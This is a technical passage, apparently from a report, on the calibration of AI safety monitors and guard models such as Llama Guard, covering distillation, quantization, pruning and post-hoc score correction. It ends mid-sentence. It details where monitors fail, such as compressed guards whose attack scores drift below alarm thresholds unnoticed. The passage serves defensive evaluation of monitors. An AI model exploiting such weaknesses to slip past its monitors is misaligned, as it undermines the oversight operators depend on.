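In standard distillation, the teacher processes each training item and produces a logit z for every label. The developer divides the logits by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 pulls the class probabilities for a prompt closer together without changing their order. Suppose a teacher gives two prompts risk scores of 0.99 and 0.999. With T = 4 these become 0.76 and 0.85, so the difference between the prompts grows from 0.009 to 0.09 and has a real effect on training.

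The student produces its own probabilities q at the same temperature. The developer then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the teacher gives "unsafe" 0.9 and the student gives it 0.7, the divergence is about 0.12. Developers often combine it with the ordinary loss on the true labels:

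loss = (1 − λ) × log loss on the true labels + λ × KL(p ‖ q)

The weight λ sets how much the student learns from the teacher rather than the labels.

If the student reproduces the teacher's softened probabilities exactly, it also reproduces the unsoftened ones, because both models used the same temperature. Softening therefore doesn't correct a teacher's overconfidence. To correct it, the developer has to apply an extra temperature to the teacher alone.

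A real student is smaller and can't separate every case the teacher can. Suppose it can't distinguish two equally common kinds of prompt, which the teacher scores 0.99 and 0.41. With T = 1, the KL loss is lowest when the student gives both kinds the average, 0.70. That is the right score if the teacher's scores are true probabilities. With T = 4, the student instead matches the average of the softened scores, 0.76 and 0.48, and its score at T = 1 is then 0.87. A perfectly calibrated teacher can therefore produce an overconfident student, although the loss on true labels will pull the score back towards 0.70.

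The alternative is to train the student only on the teacher's verdicts. Many developers do this because a commercial teacher may not provide its probabilities. A prompt the teacher scored 0.51 and one it scored 0.99 both become "unsafe", so the difference in the teacher's confidence is lost. The student can still learn intermediate scores, but they describe how often the teacher flags similar prompts, not how confident the teacher was or how often such prompts are harmful.

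### Two worked examples

Suppose a teacher labels a group of prompts with a confidence of 0.99 and is right on 85% of them. A student that imitates the teacher perfectly also reports 0.99 and is right 85% of the time. The KL loss is zero, the best possible value, even though the student has inherited the teacher's 14-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

Now suppose the student learns only from verdicts. It becomes perfectly calibrated as a predictor of those verdicts, so when its confidence is 0.90, the teacher gives the same label 90% of the time. The teacher itself is right 90% of the time. With two labels, the student is right if it agrees with a correct teacher or disagrees with a wrong one:

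chance of being right = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The student's confidence is therefore 8 points too high, even though it would look well calibrated when tested against the teacher's labels. At a confidence of 0.99, the student would have an 89% chance of being right.

This calculation assumes that the teacher's errors are equally likely on harmful and harmless prompts, and independent of whether the student agrees. Independence is the less realistic assumption, because a student learns its teacher's mistakes. Suppose the student agrees with the teacher on 90 of 100 prompts, and the teacher is wrong on 10. If all 10 errors are on prompts where the two agree, the student is right on 80, and if all 10 are where they disagree, the student is right on all 100. The figure of 82% is therefore close to the worst case for a teacher that is 90% accurate on that group of prompts. The teacher's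 accuracy may be lower on harder prompts.

### Evidence that the teacher's calibration matters

In the broadest test, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled each of 17 teacher models into the same two small image classifiers (*The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*). The teacher's calibration error explained 92% and 90% of the variation in the two students' accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy explained only 68% and 56%. These figures don't measure the students' calibration, and they are correlations across teachers that also differed in design.

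The researchers then softened the teacher's probabilities with an extra temperature of 1.5. Accuracy improved for nearly all teacher-student pairs. In the two pairs where they also measured the student's calibration, ECE fell from 0.169 to 0.087 and from 0.111 to 0.036.

Before the correction, both students were about as overconfident as they would be if they had copied the teacher's confidence but not all of its accuracy. In the first pair, the teacher was overconfident by 9.3 points and the student was 6.7 points less accurate than the teacher, so copying would produce overconfidence of 16.0 points. The student's measured overconfidence was 16.9 points. In the second pair, the teacher and student were almost equally accurate, and both were overconfident by about 11 points.

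Kim and colleagues explain the benefit by splitting an overconfident teacher's output into a calibrated part and an excess that simply repeats the true label. If k is the share of the excess, the two kinds of training signal have these weights:

weight on the true label = 1 − λ + λk

weight on the calibrated part = λ(1 − k)

With λ = 0.9 and k = 0.5, the weight on the calibrated part falls from 0.90 to 0.45, so the student learns mostly from labels it already had. The derivation assumes that the teacher's excess confidence always falls on the correct label. When the teacher is wrong, the excess reinforces the error.

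One result doesn't fit the main explanation. In the first pair, the extra temperature made the teacher slightly underconfident, which raised its calibration error from 0.081 to 0.131 by the researchers' preferred measure, yet the student still improved. Reducing the teacher's overconfidence may therefore matter more than getting its calibration exactly right, perhaps because training on the true labels pushes the student back towards overconfidence.

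An older study, *FIRST* (Shum, Xu and colleagues, 2024), found a similar benefit in language models. The researchers distilled a Llama 1 model from 33 to 7 billion parameters and a Llama 2 model from 13 to 7 billion. They stored only the teacher's five most likely tokens at each position, which held over 95% of the probability, and used validation data to choose a correcting temperature. The table gives the ECE on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions) and BoolQ (yes/no questions).

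| | Llama 1, CommonsenseQA | Llama 1, BoolQ | Llama 2, CommonsenseQA | Llama 2, BoolQ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Teacher | 0.102 | 0.077 | 0.120 | 0.068 |
| Student trained on correct answers | 0.118 | 0.065 | 0.140 | 0.084 |
| Student distilled from the teacher | 0.094 | 0.040 | 0.109 | 0.040 |
| Student distilled from the corrected teacher | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.014 |

Learning from probabilities gave a lower ECE than learning from single correct answers in all four columns, and correcting the teacher lowered it further in three. The advantage mostly held on unfamiliar questions. On science questions, the Llama 1 student trained on general instructions had an ECE of 0.181 with the uncorrected teacher and 0.071 with the corrected one. The comparison does not cover students trained on a teacher's verdicts, which would also contain the teacher's mistakes.

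### Accuracy can transfer without calibration

Distillation can make a student model more accurate without making its confidence more reliable. Huang (2026) illustrates this in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* with reliability diagrams for a large teacher and its small student.

Distillation can make a student model more accurate but less well calibrated. *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (Mishra, Krishna and Mishra, 2023) includes results for one method that trained image classifiers to match the distances and angles between the teacher's internal representations of different images. Compared with students trained without a teacher, accuracy rose for all six teacher-student pairs, but expected calibration error (ECE) also rose for three of them. This isn't surprising, since the part of the loss that matches representations doesn't involve probabilities.

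Mishra and colleagues also showed that a student can be better calibrated than its teacher. They left the teacher uncorrected and changed only the part of the student's training that uses true labels. In one version, called mixup, the student trains on blends of two images, with the label split in the same proportions as the images. A student that puts nearly all its probability on one label does badly on these blends, so training discourages extreme confidence. The student still learns to imitate the teacher on the original images.

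With ordinary distillation, the students' ECE was between 0.091 and 0.135 across the six pairs. With mixup it was between 0.042 and 0.051, lower than the teacher's in every case, and accuracy was higher too. The improvement also held under some distribution shift. On images with simulated frost, ECE was 0.049 with mixup and 0.188 with ordinary distillation. But developers of text monitors can't assume that the method will work, because blending two prompts may produce meaningless text, whereas blended images are still usable for training.

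Huang takes another approach, in which the small model outputs a set of probability distributions instead of one. The set contains the large model's distribution with high probability. A wide set is a sign to the operator that the small model's answer is a poor substitute for the large model's. However, the large model is the reference, so the set can cover its distribution even when that distribution is miscalibrated.

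### Distilled safety classifiers

Developers of distilled safety monitors have paid more attention to the monitors' verdicts than to their confidence. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 8B to label about 97,000 prompts as safe or as belonging to one of seven categories of harm. They used those labels to train student models ranging from networks with about 4 million parameters to a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They tested every model on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts that the teacher had not labelled.

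| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |

The students performed nearly as well as a teacher at least 16 times their size, and DistilBERT took about 24 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary desktop processor. But Cruz Filho and colleagues did not report ECE, a Brier score or a reliability diagram, so the study doesn't show whether a score of 0.9 from these students corresponds to roughly a 90% chance of harm.

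There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The training labels were the teacher's verdicts, with a few corrections for known blind spots, so the students learned to predict the teacher. The teacher's two error rates were very different. On a service where 10% of prompts are harmful, about 3% of the prompts passed by a teacher with the error rates in the table would be harmful. A student that had learned the teacher's verdicts perfectly would score all of those harmful prompts near zero.

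The recipe also gave extra weight to rare categories, which distorts the scores of students that output a separate probability for each category. If a harmful example counts w times as much as a harmless one, and the true probability is p, the score that minimises the loss is:

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

The weight was the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12. That gives self-harm, the rarest category, a weight of about eight. An item with a 10% chance of being in that category would score about 0.47, and the fixed threshold of 0.5 would correspond to a probability of only 11%.

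Cruz Filho and colleagues call this weighting the only decisive part of the recipe. Without it, one small student caught 26.0% of harmful prompts instead of 48.7%, while its false-alarm rate fell from 16.7% to 9.0%. But they kept the threshold at 0.5 in both cases, so some or all of the benefit could have come from the weighting acting as a lower threshold. If so, they could have got that benefit by lowering the threshold, without distorting the scores.

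They could also have saved more of the teacher's information by storing the probability of "unsafe" that Llama Guard 3 computes before it writes its verdict. This would have added only one number per prompt.

Verified labels can remove the teacher's mistakes from the final stage of training, but they don't guarantee calibrated scores. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built guards with 1.6 to 2 billion parameters for AI agents that operate phone apps. They first trained the guards to reproduce verdicts and written reasons from a teacher model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then used reinforcement learning with rewards based on what each action had done in a test environment. The 2-billion-parameter guard intercepted 76.2% of violations, up from 64.5% before training, and premature interventions fell from 58.6% to 5.2%.

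Zhang and colleagues say that this second stage calibrates the guard, by which they mean that it adjusts the timing of the guard's interventions. For most actions, a correct verdict earned one point and a wrong one lost a point. If an action has a 70% chance of being unsafe, a guard that always answers "unsafe" earns 0.4 points on average, while one that answers "unsafe" 70% of the time earns 0.16. The reward therefore pushes the guard's probability of answering "unsafe" towards 1, even though the true probability that the action is unsafe is 0.7. A developer who needs usable confidence scores could instead train on the verified labels with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as log loss or the Brier score.

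## What quantization and pruning do to a monitor's confidence

Quantization and pruning shrink an existing model, whereas distillation trains a new small one. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and pruning removes weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers. Both reduce the memory or compute needed to run a monitor, but they also change the logits used to compute its risk score.

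### How compression changes the logits

A model's weights usually take up 16 bits each. With 4 bits, a weight can have only 16 different values, so the developer has to round it. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, describe how Meta did this for a guard model that runs on phones. Each group of 256 weights shares a scale s, which is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 7.5. A weight w then becomes:

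rounded weight = s × round(w / s)

The whole number in the middle can only run from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.15, s is 0.02, and a weight of 0.033 becomes 0.04.

A monitor computes each logit from these weights with a very large number of multiplications and additions. The rounding errors partly cancel, and the remainder depends on the input. Compression can therefore shift the same monitor's score towards "unsafe" on one prompt and towards "safe" on another.

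Some methods also round the activations. Dynamic quantization computes their range for each input, while static quantization fixes it in advance from sample inputs. GPTQ, a popular method for quantizing weights, uses sample text to find the rounding that changes each layer's output least. Engineers call these samples "calibration data", but they aren't used to calibrate the model's probabilities.

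Pruning removes parts of a model entirely, so developers look for parts that seem to do little. They commonly test a layer by measuring how similar its output is to its input, averaged over some ordinary text. A layer that barely changes its input on ordinary text could still matter for unusual inputs, which may include the attacks a monitor is meant to catch.

### Why borderline verdicts change first

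Suppose compression shifts the gap between a monitor's two label logits by 0.5 towards "safe". If the original monitor preferred "unsafe" by 0.3, the probability of "unsafe" falls from 57% to 45% and the verdict flips. If it preferred "unsafe" by 6, the probability falls only from 99.8% to 99.6%.

*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the top two labels swap places when the second label's logit gains more on the first's than the original gap between them. If no logit moves by as much as half the gap, the verdict can't change. Flips can be very rare when the shifts are small. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), converting 210 image classifiers to 8 bits changed only 240 of 964,920 predictions, although the classifiers had already been trained with simulated rounding.

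Operators rarely set the alarm threshold at exactly 0.5, so the borderline cases that matter are those near the threshold they choose. In Biswas's tests, Prompt-Guard-2 86M needed a threshold of 0.004. A downward shift of 0.5 in log-odds would move an attack's score from 0.006 to 0.0037, and the operator would miss it. The detector would label the attack "safe" both times, with confidence above 99%, so a test that compared only labels would find no change.

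Compression can change many answers with little effect on average accuracy, because some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between an original and a compressed model on the same questions. The median share of answers that changed in either of these directions was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Uncertain answers are the most likely to change. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of 50 quantized models in which high-uncertainty responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

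### Quantization in general question answering

Most of the evidence on confidence comes from general question answering rather than monitoring. In an early study, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) applied 4-bit GPTQ quantization to models from the BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and LLaMA families. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely ending to a short passage, four models with about 7 billion parameters lost between 0.6 and 3.1 percentage points of confidence in the right answer. Confidence changed most on questions where the original model had been unsure.

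LLaMA's calibration error on HellaSwag rose from 0.378 to about 0.419. Its average confidence in its chosen answers fell only from 96.8% to 96.5%, so calibration error most likely rose because the model made more mistakes with nearly the same confidence. Calibration error fell in some other cases, including for the smallest BLOOM and OPT models on BoolQ.

Yang and colleagues found similarly mixed results in newer models, with quantization damaging accuracy more consistently than calibration. They quantized eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to 4 bits and tested them on nine datasets. Depending on which of four standard methods they used, accuracy fell in 76% to 85% of the 72 model-dataset pairs, and the Brier score worsened in 78% to 86%. ECE worsened in only 58% to 67%, and the lower figure is not far from the 50% expected by chance.

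In one of the nine datasets, the model chooses between two labels, "answerable" and "unanswerable", which is closer to a monitor's task. Models quantized with GPTQ, using Wikipedia as the sample text, agreed with the originals on 74% of these questions. When Yang and colleagues drew three-quarters of the sample text from questions that were hard for the original model to decide, agreement rose to 85%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from one 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and without it agreement was 94%.

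A quantized model can agree more closely with the original and still be less well calibrated. With AWQ, another 4-bit method, the borderline questions again gave slightly better agreement than Wikipedia text, but a worse ECE (0.250 compared with 0.212).

### Whether quantization rearranges confidence across subjects

If quantization affects a monitor's confidence unevenly, it could make that confidence much less reliable for one of the many kinds of harm the monitor covers. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested for uneven effects using trivia. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the same 3,000 questions at 16 bits and at roughly 5 bits per weight. The table gives two measures of how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the usual ranking measure, and the M-ratio divides a similar quantity by an estimate of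 how well the model performed the task.

| Subject | M-ratio, 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, 5-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arts | 1.542 | 0.606 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| Science | 1.436 | 1.352 | 0.643 | 0.619 |
| Geography | 0.798 | 1.210 | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| History | 0.470 | 0.615 | 0.672 | 0.669 |

Arts fell from best to worst among the subjects when ranked by M-ratio, although its AUROC rose slightly and the AUROC ranking didn't change. Cacioli attributes the change in ranking to the M-ratio's denominator, which was small and changed by different amounts in each subject, and recommends AUROC for comparisons across formats.

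The M-ratio may also be noisy. In Cacioli's earlier test of the same model at the same 5-bit precision, but with different questions, science had the lowest M-ratio, at 0.788. In the new test it had the highest (though another passage of the paper puts arts last in both tests). AUROC changes by at most 0.04, which chance could explain with 581 to 956 questions per subject. These results are therefore weak evidence that quantization rearranges confidence, and they cover only one model.

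### Removing attention layers

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) pruned five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They removed up to 16 of each model's 32 or 36 attention layers, one at a time, starting with the layers that changed their input least.

Removing layers reduced accuracy only slightly at first. Mistral 7B answered 83.6% of BoolQ questions correctly before pruning, 83.0% without eight layers, 77.2% without 12 and 50.1% without 16. The researchers found that pruning worsened calibration in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and that in 30 of the 40, calibration fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not. The two Qwen models were a partial exception. Their ECE improved on sentiment tasks, perhaps because their confidence fell along with their accuracy.

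The fluctuations appeared in all 25 combinations with sentiment or text-comparison tasks but in only five of the 15 with multiple-choice questions. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that this is because sentiment labels are only one or two tokens long, so noise in a single token's logit can't average out over a longer answer. Guard models also answer with a short label, so they may have the same problem. But the tested models weren't fine-tuned for these tasks, and some were guessing even before pruning, such as Llama 2, which got 49% on one two-label sentiment set. A guard trained to output "safe" or "unsafe" may have larger gaps between its logits and be more stable.

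### When a new threshold would be enough

Compression can shift all of a classifier's scores while leaving their order nearly intact. *TamilEOT* (2026) gives an example from outside safety, a small speech classifier that detects when a caller has finished talking. Static 8-bit quantization cut the accuracy of its smallest version by 4.0 points, but AUROC fell only from 0.904 to 0.899. The old cut-off no longer fit the shifted scores, and moving it would probably recover most of the loss. In a larger, 20-million-parameter version, accuracy fell by 12.8 points and AUROC from 0.922 to 0.792, so the classifier had lost much of its ability to tell whether a caller had finished.

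Dynamic 8-bit quantization did almost no harm to either version. But in *A Generalized Optimization Engine (GOE) for Edge AI Inference Acceleration* (2026), a simple dynamic 8-bit method reduced the accuracy of two language models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, because a few activations were extremely large. Another 8-bit format left the same models' accuracy essentially unchanged. The number of bits is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular monitor will behave.

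### Evidence from compressed monitors

There is much less direct evidence on monitors. Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, Meta's guard for phones, combines several kinds of compression. Fedorov and colleagues cut the model from 16 layers to 12, narrowed the layers, stored the weights in 4 bits and rounded many activations to 8 bits. They also reduced the output vocabulary from about 128,000 tokens to the 20 that the guard uses, and distilled the result from a larger guard. The model shrank from 2.8 to 0.4 gigabytes. The table compares it with the ordinary Llama Guard 3-1B in five of the nine languages the researchers tested.

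| Language | F1, ordinary | F1, compressed | False-alarm rate, ordinary | False-alarm rate, compressed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |

In English, the compressed guard performed slightly better than the original. In German, its false-alarm rate more than doubled but its F1 was almost the same, so it probably caught more harmful items too. A general shift of the German scores towards "unsafe" would produce this pattern. An operator who tested only in English, or looked only at F1, would not notice the increase in false alarms.

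Fedorov and colleagues report no calibration measures such as ECE, Brier score or a reliability diagram, so we can't tell from their results whether the compressed guard's confidence is as reliable as the ordinary one's. Their comparison also can't isolate the effect of compression, because the two guards were fine-tuned separately and only the compressed one learned from a larger teacher.

Activation probes have a different problem, because compressing the watched model changes their input even when the probes stay the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes a way to test this, using probes trained on the original Gemma and Qwen models to score activations from quantized versions. The test measures ECE, AUROC and the catch rate at fixed false-alarm rates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that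 quantizing the watched model damaged existing probes much less than fine-tuning it to refuse more requests. This is reassuring about detection, but it doesn't show that a given score still corresponds to the same probability.

### A paired test of the original and compressed monitor

An operator can answer most of these questions by running both monitors on the same labelled items, each at the threshold it uses in deployment. The test should use the exact compressed file that will run, because Singh found that drawing a different sample of text for the quantizer was enough to reverse the ranking of two 4-bit methods in five of eight comparisons.

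The first step is to count the changed verdicts in each direction, separately for attacks and harmless items. In this made-up example, the original monitor misses 20% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| | Both flag | Only original flags | Only compressed flags | Neither flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 attacks | 760 | 40 | 30 | 170 |
| 20,000 harmless items | 160 | 40 | 140 | 19,660 |

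Overall accuracy falls only from 98.1% to 97.6%, but the false-alarm rate rises from 1.0% to 1.5%, giving reviewers 50% more false alarms. The miss rate rises by just one point, even though the verdict changed on 70 attacks. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains that the share of changed results is the sum of changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, while the change in accuracy is the difference between them.

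The operator should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. Failing to find a difference isn't proof that there is none, because a small test would miss it. Singh recommends a test that declares two models equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the chosen margin. In the example, the interval for the change in the miss rate runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 points, so the test can't certify the compressed monitor to within two points. For an 80% chance of certification when the true difference is zero, the number of items needed is about:

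n = 6.18 × d / m²

Here d is the share of items whose verdict changes and m is the margin. With d = 0.07 and m = 0.02, the operator needs about 1,080 attacks. Singh derived the formula for accuracy, but it applies equally to a miss rate if all the items are attacks. It does not certify calibration. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited had stated a numerical margin in advance.

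The second step is to compare calibration by class. The tester draws reliability diagrams for both monitors using the same bins, and calculates the average risk score separately for attacks and harmless items. Pooled figures aren't enough. In *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026), one compressed model kept 71% accuracy on BoolQ while giving the same answer to 97 of 100 questions, and its balanced accuracy was only 52.6%. The tester should also repeat the comparison for each language and category of harm that has enough items.

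Finally, the tester examines scores near the alarm threshold, using log-odds because large relative changes in small probabilities look negligible as raw differences. If 95% of items move by less than 0.5 in log-odds, most verdict changes around a threshold of 0.004 will involve items that the original monitor scored between 0.0024 and 0.0066. Labelling extra items from that range gives a better estimate of how many attacks now fall below the threshold. If attacks and harmless items have moved by about the same amount, a new threshold or a correction to the scores may be enough. If the attacks have moved down into the range of ordinary harmless items, neither fix will separate them again.

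## Correcting a monitor's scores after training

An operator can often correct a monitor's scores without retraining it, by passing each score through a fixed function before anyone uses it. Most of these functions work on the log-odds, z. For a guard model, z is the gap between its "unsafe" and "safe" logits. For other monitors, the operator can calculate it from the risk score p:

z = log( p / (1 − p) )

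### Corrections that need labelled items

Temperature scaling applies the softening used in distillation to the monitor's own scores. It divides z by a temperature T and converts the result back into a probability:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z / T))

A logit of 4 gives a score of 98% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 2 and 73% at 4. Temperatures below 1 push scores towards 0% and 100% instead. The operator tries different temperatures on the calibration set and usually keeps the one with the lowest log loss. Because the temperature is the only number to fit, a few hundred labelled items may be enough.

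Temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. If a monitor scores all its alarms above 0.5 but only 10% of them are real, the scores will stay above 0.5 at any temperature. Shen proved a version of this limit for stated confidence, and the limit applied to eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set in the study.

Platt scaling adds a shift, b, and replaces 1/T with a slope, a:

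corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The shift can correct a monitor whose scores are too high or too low overall. In one of Shen's tests, the ECE of Gemma3-1B fell from 0.687 to 0.262 with temperature scaling and to 0.030 with Platt scaling. But the model answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly, and its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so Platt scaling must have reached that low ECE by giving nearly every answer a confidence of about 25%.

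Neither method can correct a score of exactly 0 or 1, because its log-odds are infinite. The operator has to replace those scores first, as when calculating log loss.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a formula. It finds the non-decreasing step function g that best fits the labels:

minimise Σ (g(p_i) − y_i)², where g never falls as p rises

The usual algorithm sorts the items by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scored group has the higher share of harmful items. Each item's corrected score is the share of harmful items in its final group. Suppose eight items, from lowest score to highest, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means harmful. Their corrected scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 1.

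This flexibility helps when the reliability diagram has an unusual shape, but *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) notes that it also makes the result more variable when the calibration set is small. When harm is rare, the lowest-scored items in the calibration set can also include no attacks. Those items then all get a corrected score of zero, implying to an operator that attacks in that range are impossible.

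Isotonic regression also creates ties by turning different scores into the same one. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, which left fewer possible thresholds. *ConformalGuard* points out that the method becomes a lookup table when a monitor's original scores take only a handful of distinct values.

### Corrections that need no labels

Contextual calibration measures a guard model's bias by giving it an input with no content, such as a single space. It divides each label's probability by the probability that label got on the blank input, then rescales the results to add up to one. In log-odds this is a subtraction:

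corrected z = z − z_blank

Contextual calibration assumes that a blank input should score 0.5 and shifts every other score by the same amount in log-odds. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method adds about 5.3 to the log-odds that each prompt is unsafe. This raises a risk score of 0.01 to 0.67. But a blank prompt is safe, so WildGuard's score for it isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

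Batch calibration estimates the bias from a batch of unlabelled items instead. If m is their average risk score, then:

corrected z = z − log( m / (1 − m) )

This correction pulls the scores towards an even split between the two labels, so it is a poor choice when harm is rare. If a monitor's scores average 0.01 because about 1% of items are harmful, the correction turns a score of 0.01 into 0.5.

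The table compares the five methods.

| Method | Data needed | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | A few hundred labelled items | Scores are too extreme, or not extreme enough, on both sides of 0.5 |
| Platt scaling | A few hundred labelled items, including enough harmful ones | Scores are also too high or too low overall |
| Isotonic regression | Preferably thousands of labelled items | The error has a shape that the other two can't follow |
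| Contextual calibration | The guard's prompt and its probabilities | There are no labels, and the blank input seems a fair measure of bias |
| Batch calibration | Unlabelled items from the traffic to be monitored | Harmful and harmless items are about equally common |

For most monitors, Platt scaling is probably the best first choice, because errors in the overall level of the scores are so common.

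### Results on guard models

Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration on the nine guards in their 2024 study. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used that temperature on all the other datasets. The table gives the average ECE across seven prompt sets for the six guards that can label prompts.

| Guard | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
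|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.291 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.241 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.213 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.217 | 0.295 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.287 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.213 |

The benefit of temperature scaling is even smaller than the table's averages indicate, because they include XSTest itself. Llama Guard's ECE on XSTest fell from 0.205 to 0.094, which accounts for nearly three-quarters of its total improvement. On the other six sets, temperature scaling changed each guard's average ECE by at most 0.01, lowering it for three guards and raising it for the other three.

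Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for prompts. But two of the seven sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so any correction that raises scores will appear to improve calibration on them. Contextual calibration cut WildGuard's ECE on HarmBench from 0.063 to 0.001 but raised it from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation set, where about a third of the prompts are harmful. Without the two harmful-only sets, contextual calibration would raise Llama Guard 2's average ECE from 0.207 to 0.220 instead of lowering it. Since real traffic is mostly harmless, an operator should be wary of this method.

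Results on jailbreak prompts fit the same explanation. Contextual calibration lowered Llama Guard 2's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.596 to 0.350. But Aegis-Guard-Defensive leans towards "unsafe" on a blank prompt, so the method pushed its scores down, and its ECE rose from 0.404 to 0.545.

When the guards classified responses, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine by 0.005 to 0.033, while contextual calibration raised it for seven. On responses to jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard's ECE averaged 0.317 across the ten watched models before correction, 0.290 with temperature scaling, 0.286 with contextual calibration and 0.313 with batch calibration. Its ECE still differed between watched models after temperature scaling, at 0.089 on Llama 2's responses and 0.469 on Solar's.

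### Why a correction may not transfer

A correction usually holds on new items from the same source. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, fitted Platt scaling to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on half of a set of academic questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.190 to 0.091 on that half and from 0.183 to 0.090 on the other half.

Different sources of questions can need very different corrections. In Shen's study of stated confidence, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on questions that invite misconceptions. A temperature of 0.97 leaves a confidence of 0.95 almost unchanged, while 8.94 lowers it to 0.58. Using 8.94 on the science questions, which the model answered correctly 88% of the time, would make a well-calibrated model badly underconfident.

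Labelled examples from a monitor's new setting help correct its scores, though perhaps less than some advice suggests. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman recommends refitting the monitor on 50 to 200 such examples and estimates that this typically removes 80% to 90% of the added calibration error. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on 100 items from WildGuardMix's training data. Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuardMix prompts was 0.286 before correction, 0.260 with a temperature fitted on XSTest and 0.199 with the local one. Across three versions of Llama Guard, on both prompts and responses, the local temperature removed only 18% to 30% of the total error. Platt scaling might have removed more, since these guards produced far more false negatives than false positives, and a temperature can't correct a bias towards one label.

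The calibration set also needs enough harmless items. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a classifier with 124 million parameters that scores Polish text for five categories of harm. On a set of 520 adversarial prompts, the classifier still ranked items well but gave harmful ones much lower scores than before. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, fitted on data like the classifier's training data, did not fix the low scores. Fitting a separate temperature for each category on part of the adversarial set recovered the lost performance.

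This is weak evidence that temperature scaling transfers better than the other two methods, because only temperature scaling used data from the new set. It also leaves the ranking within each category unchanged, so a new threshold alone could have produced the same verdicts. Crime was involved in 97% of the new prompts, and when thresholds were tuned on those prompts, the classifier flagged every safe input as crime. Refitting on balanced data made the classifier usable again, but it then caught fewer of the adversarial prompts.

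Sometimes only the mix of texts changes, while the chance that any given text is harmful stays the same. An operator can then refit the correction, giving more weight to the old labelled texts that resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that this works only if the old texts cover the whole range of the new ones.

### Adjusting for a different base rate

If the only difference is that harm is rarer, the operator can calculate the correction without new labels. Suppose a fraction A of harmful items and a fraction B of harmless items get a particular score. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item with that score is harmful are:

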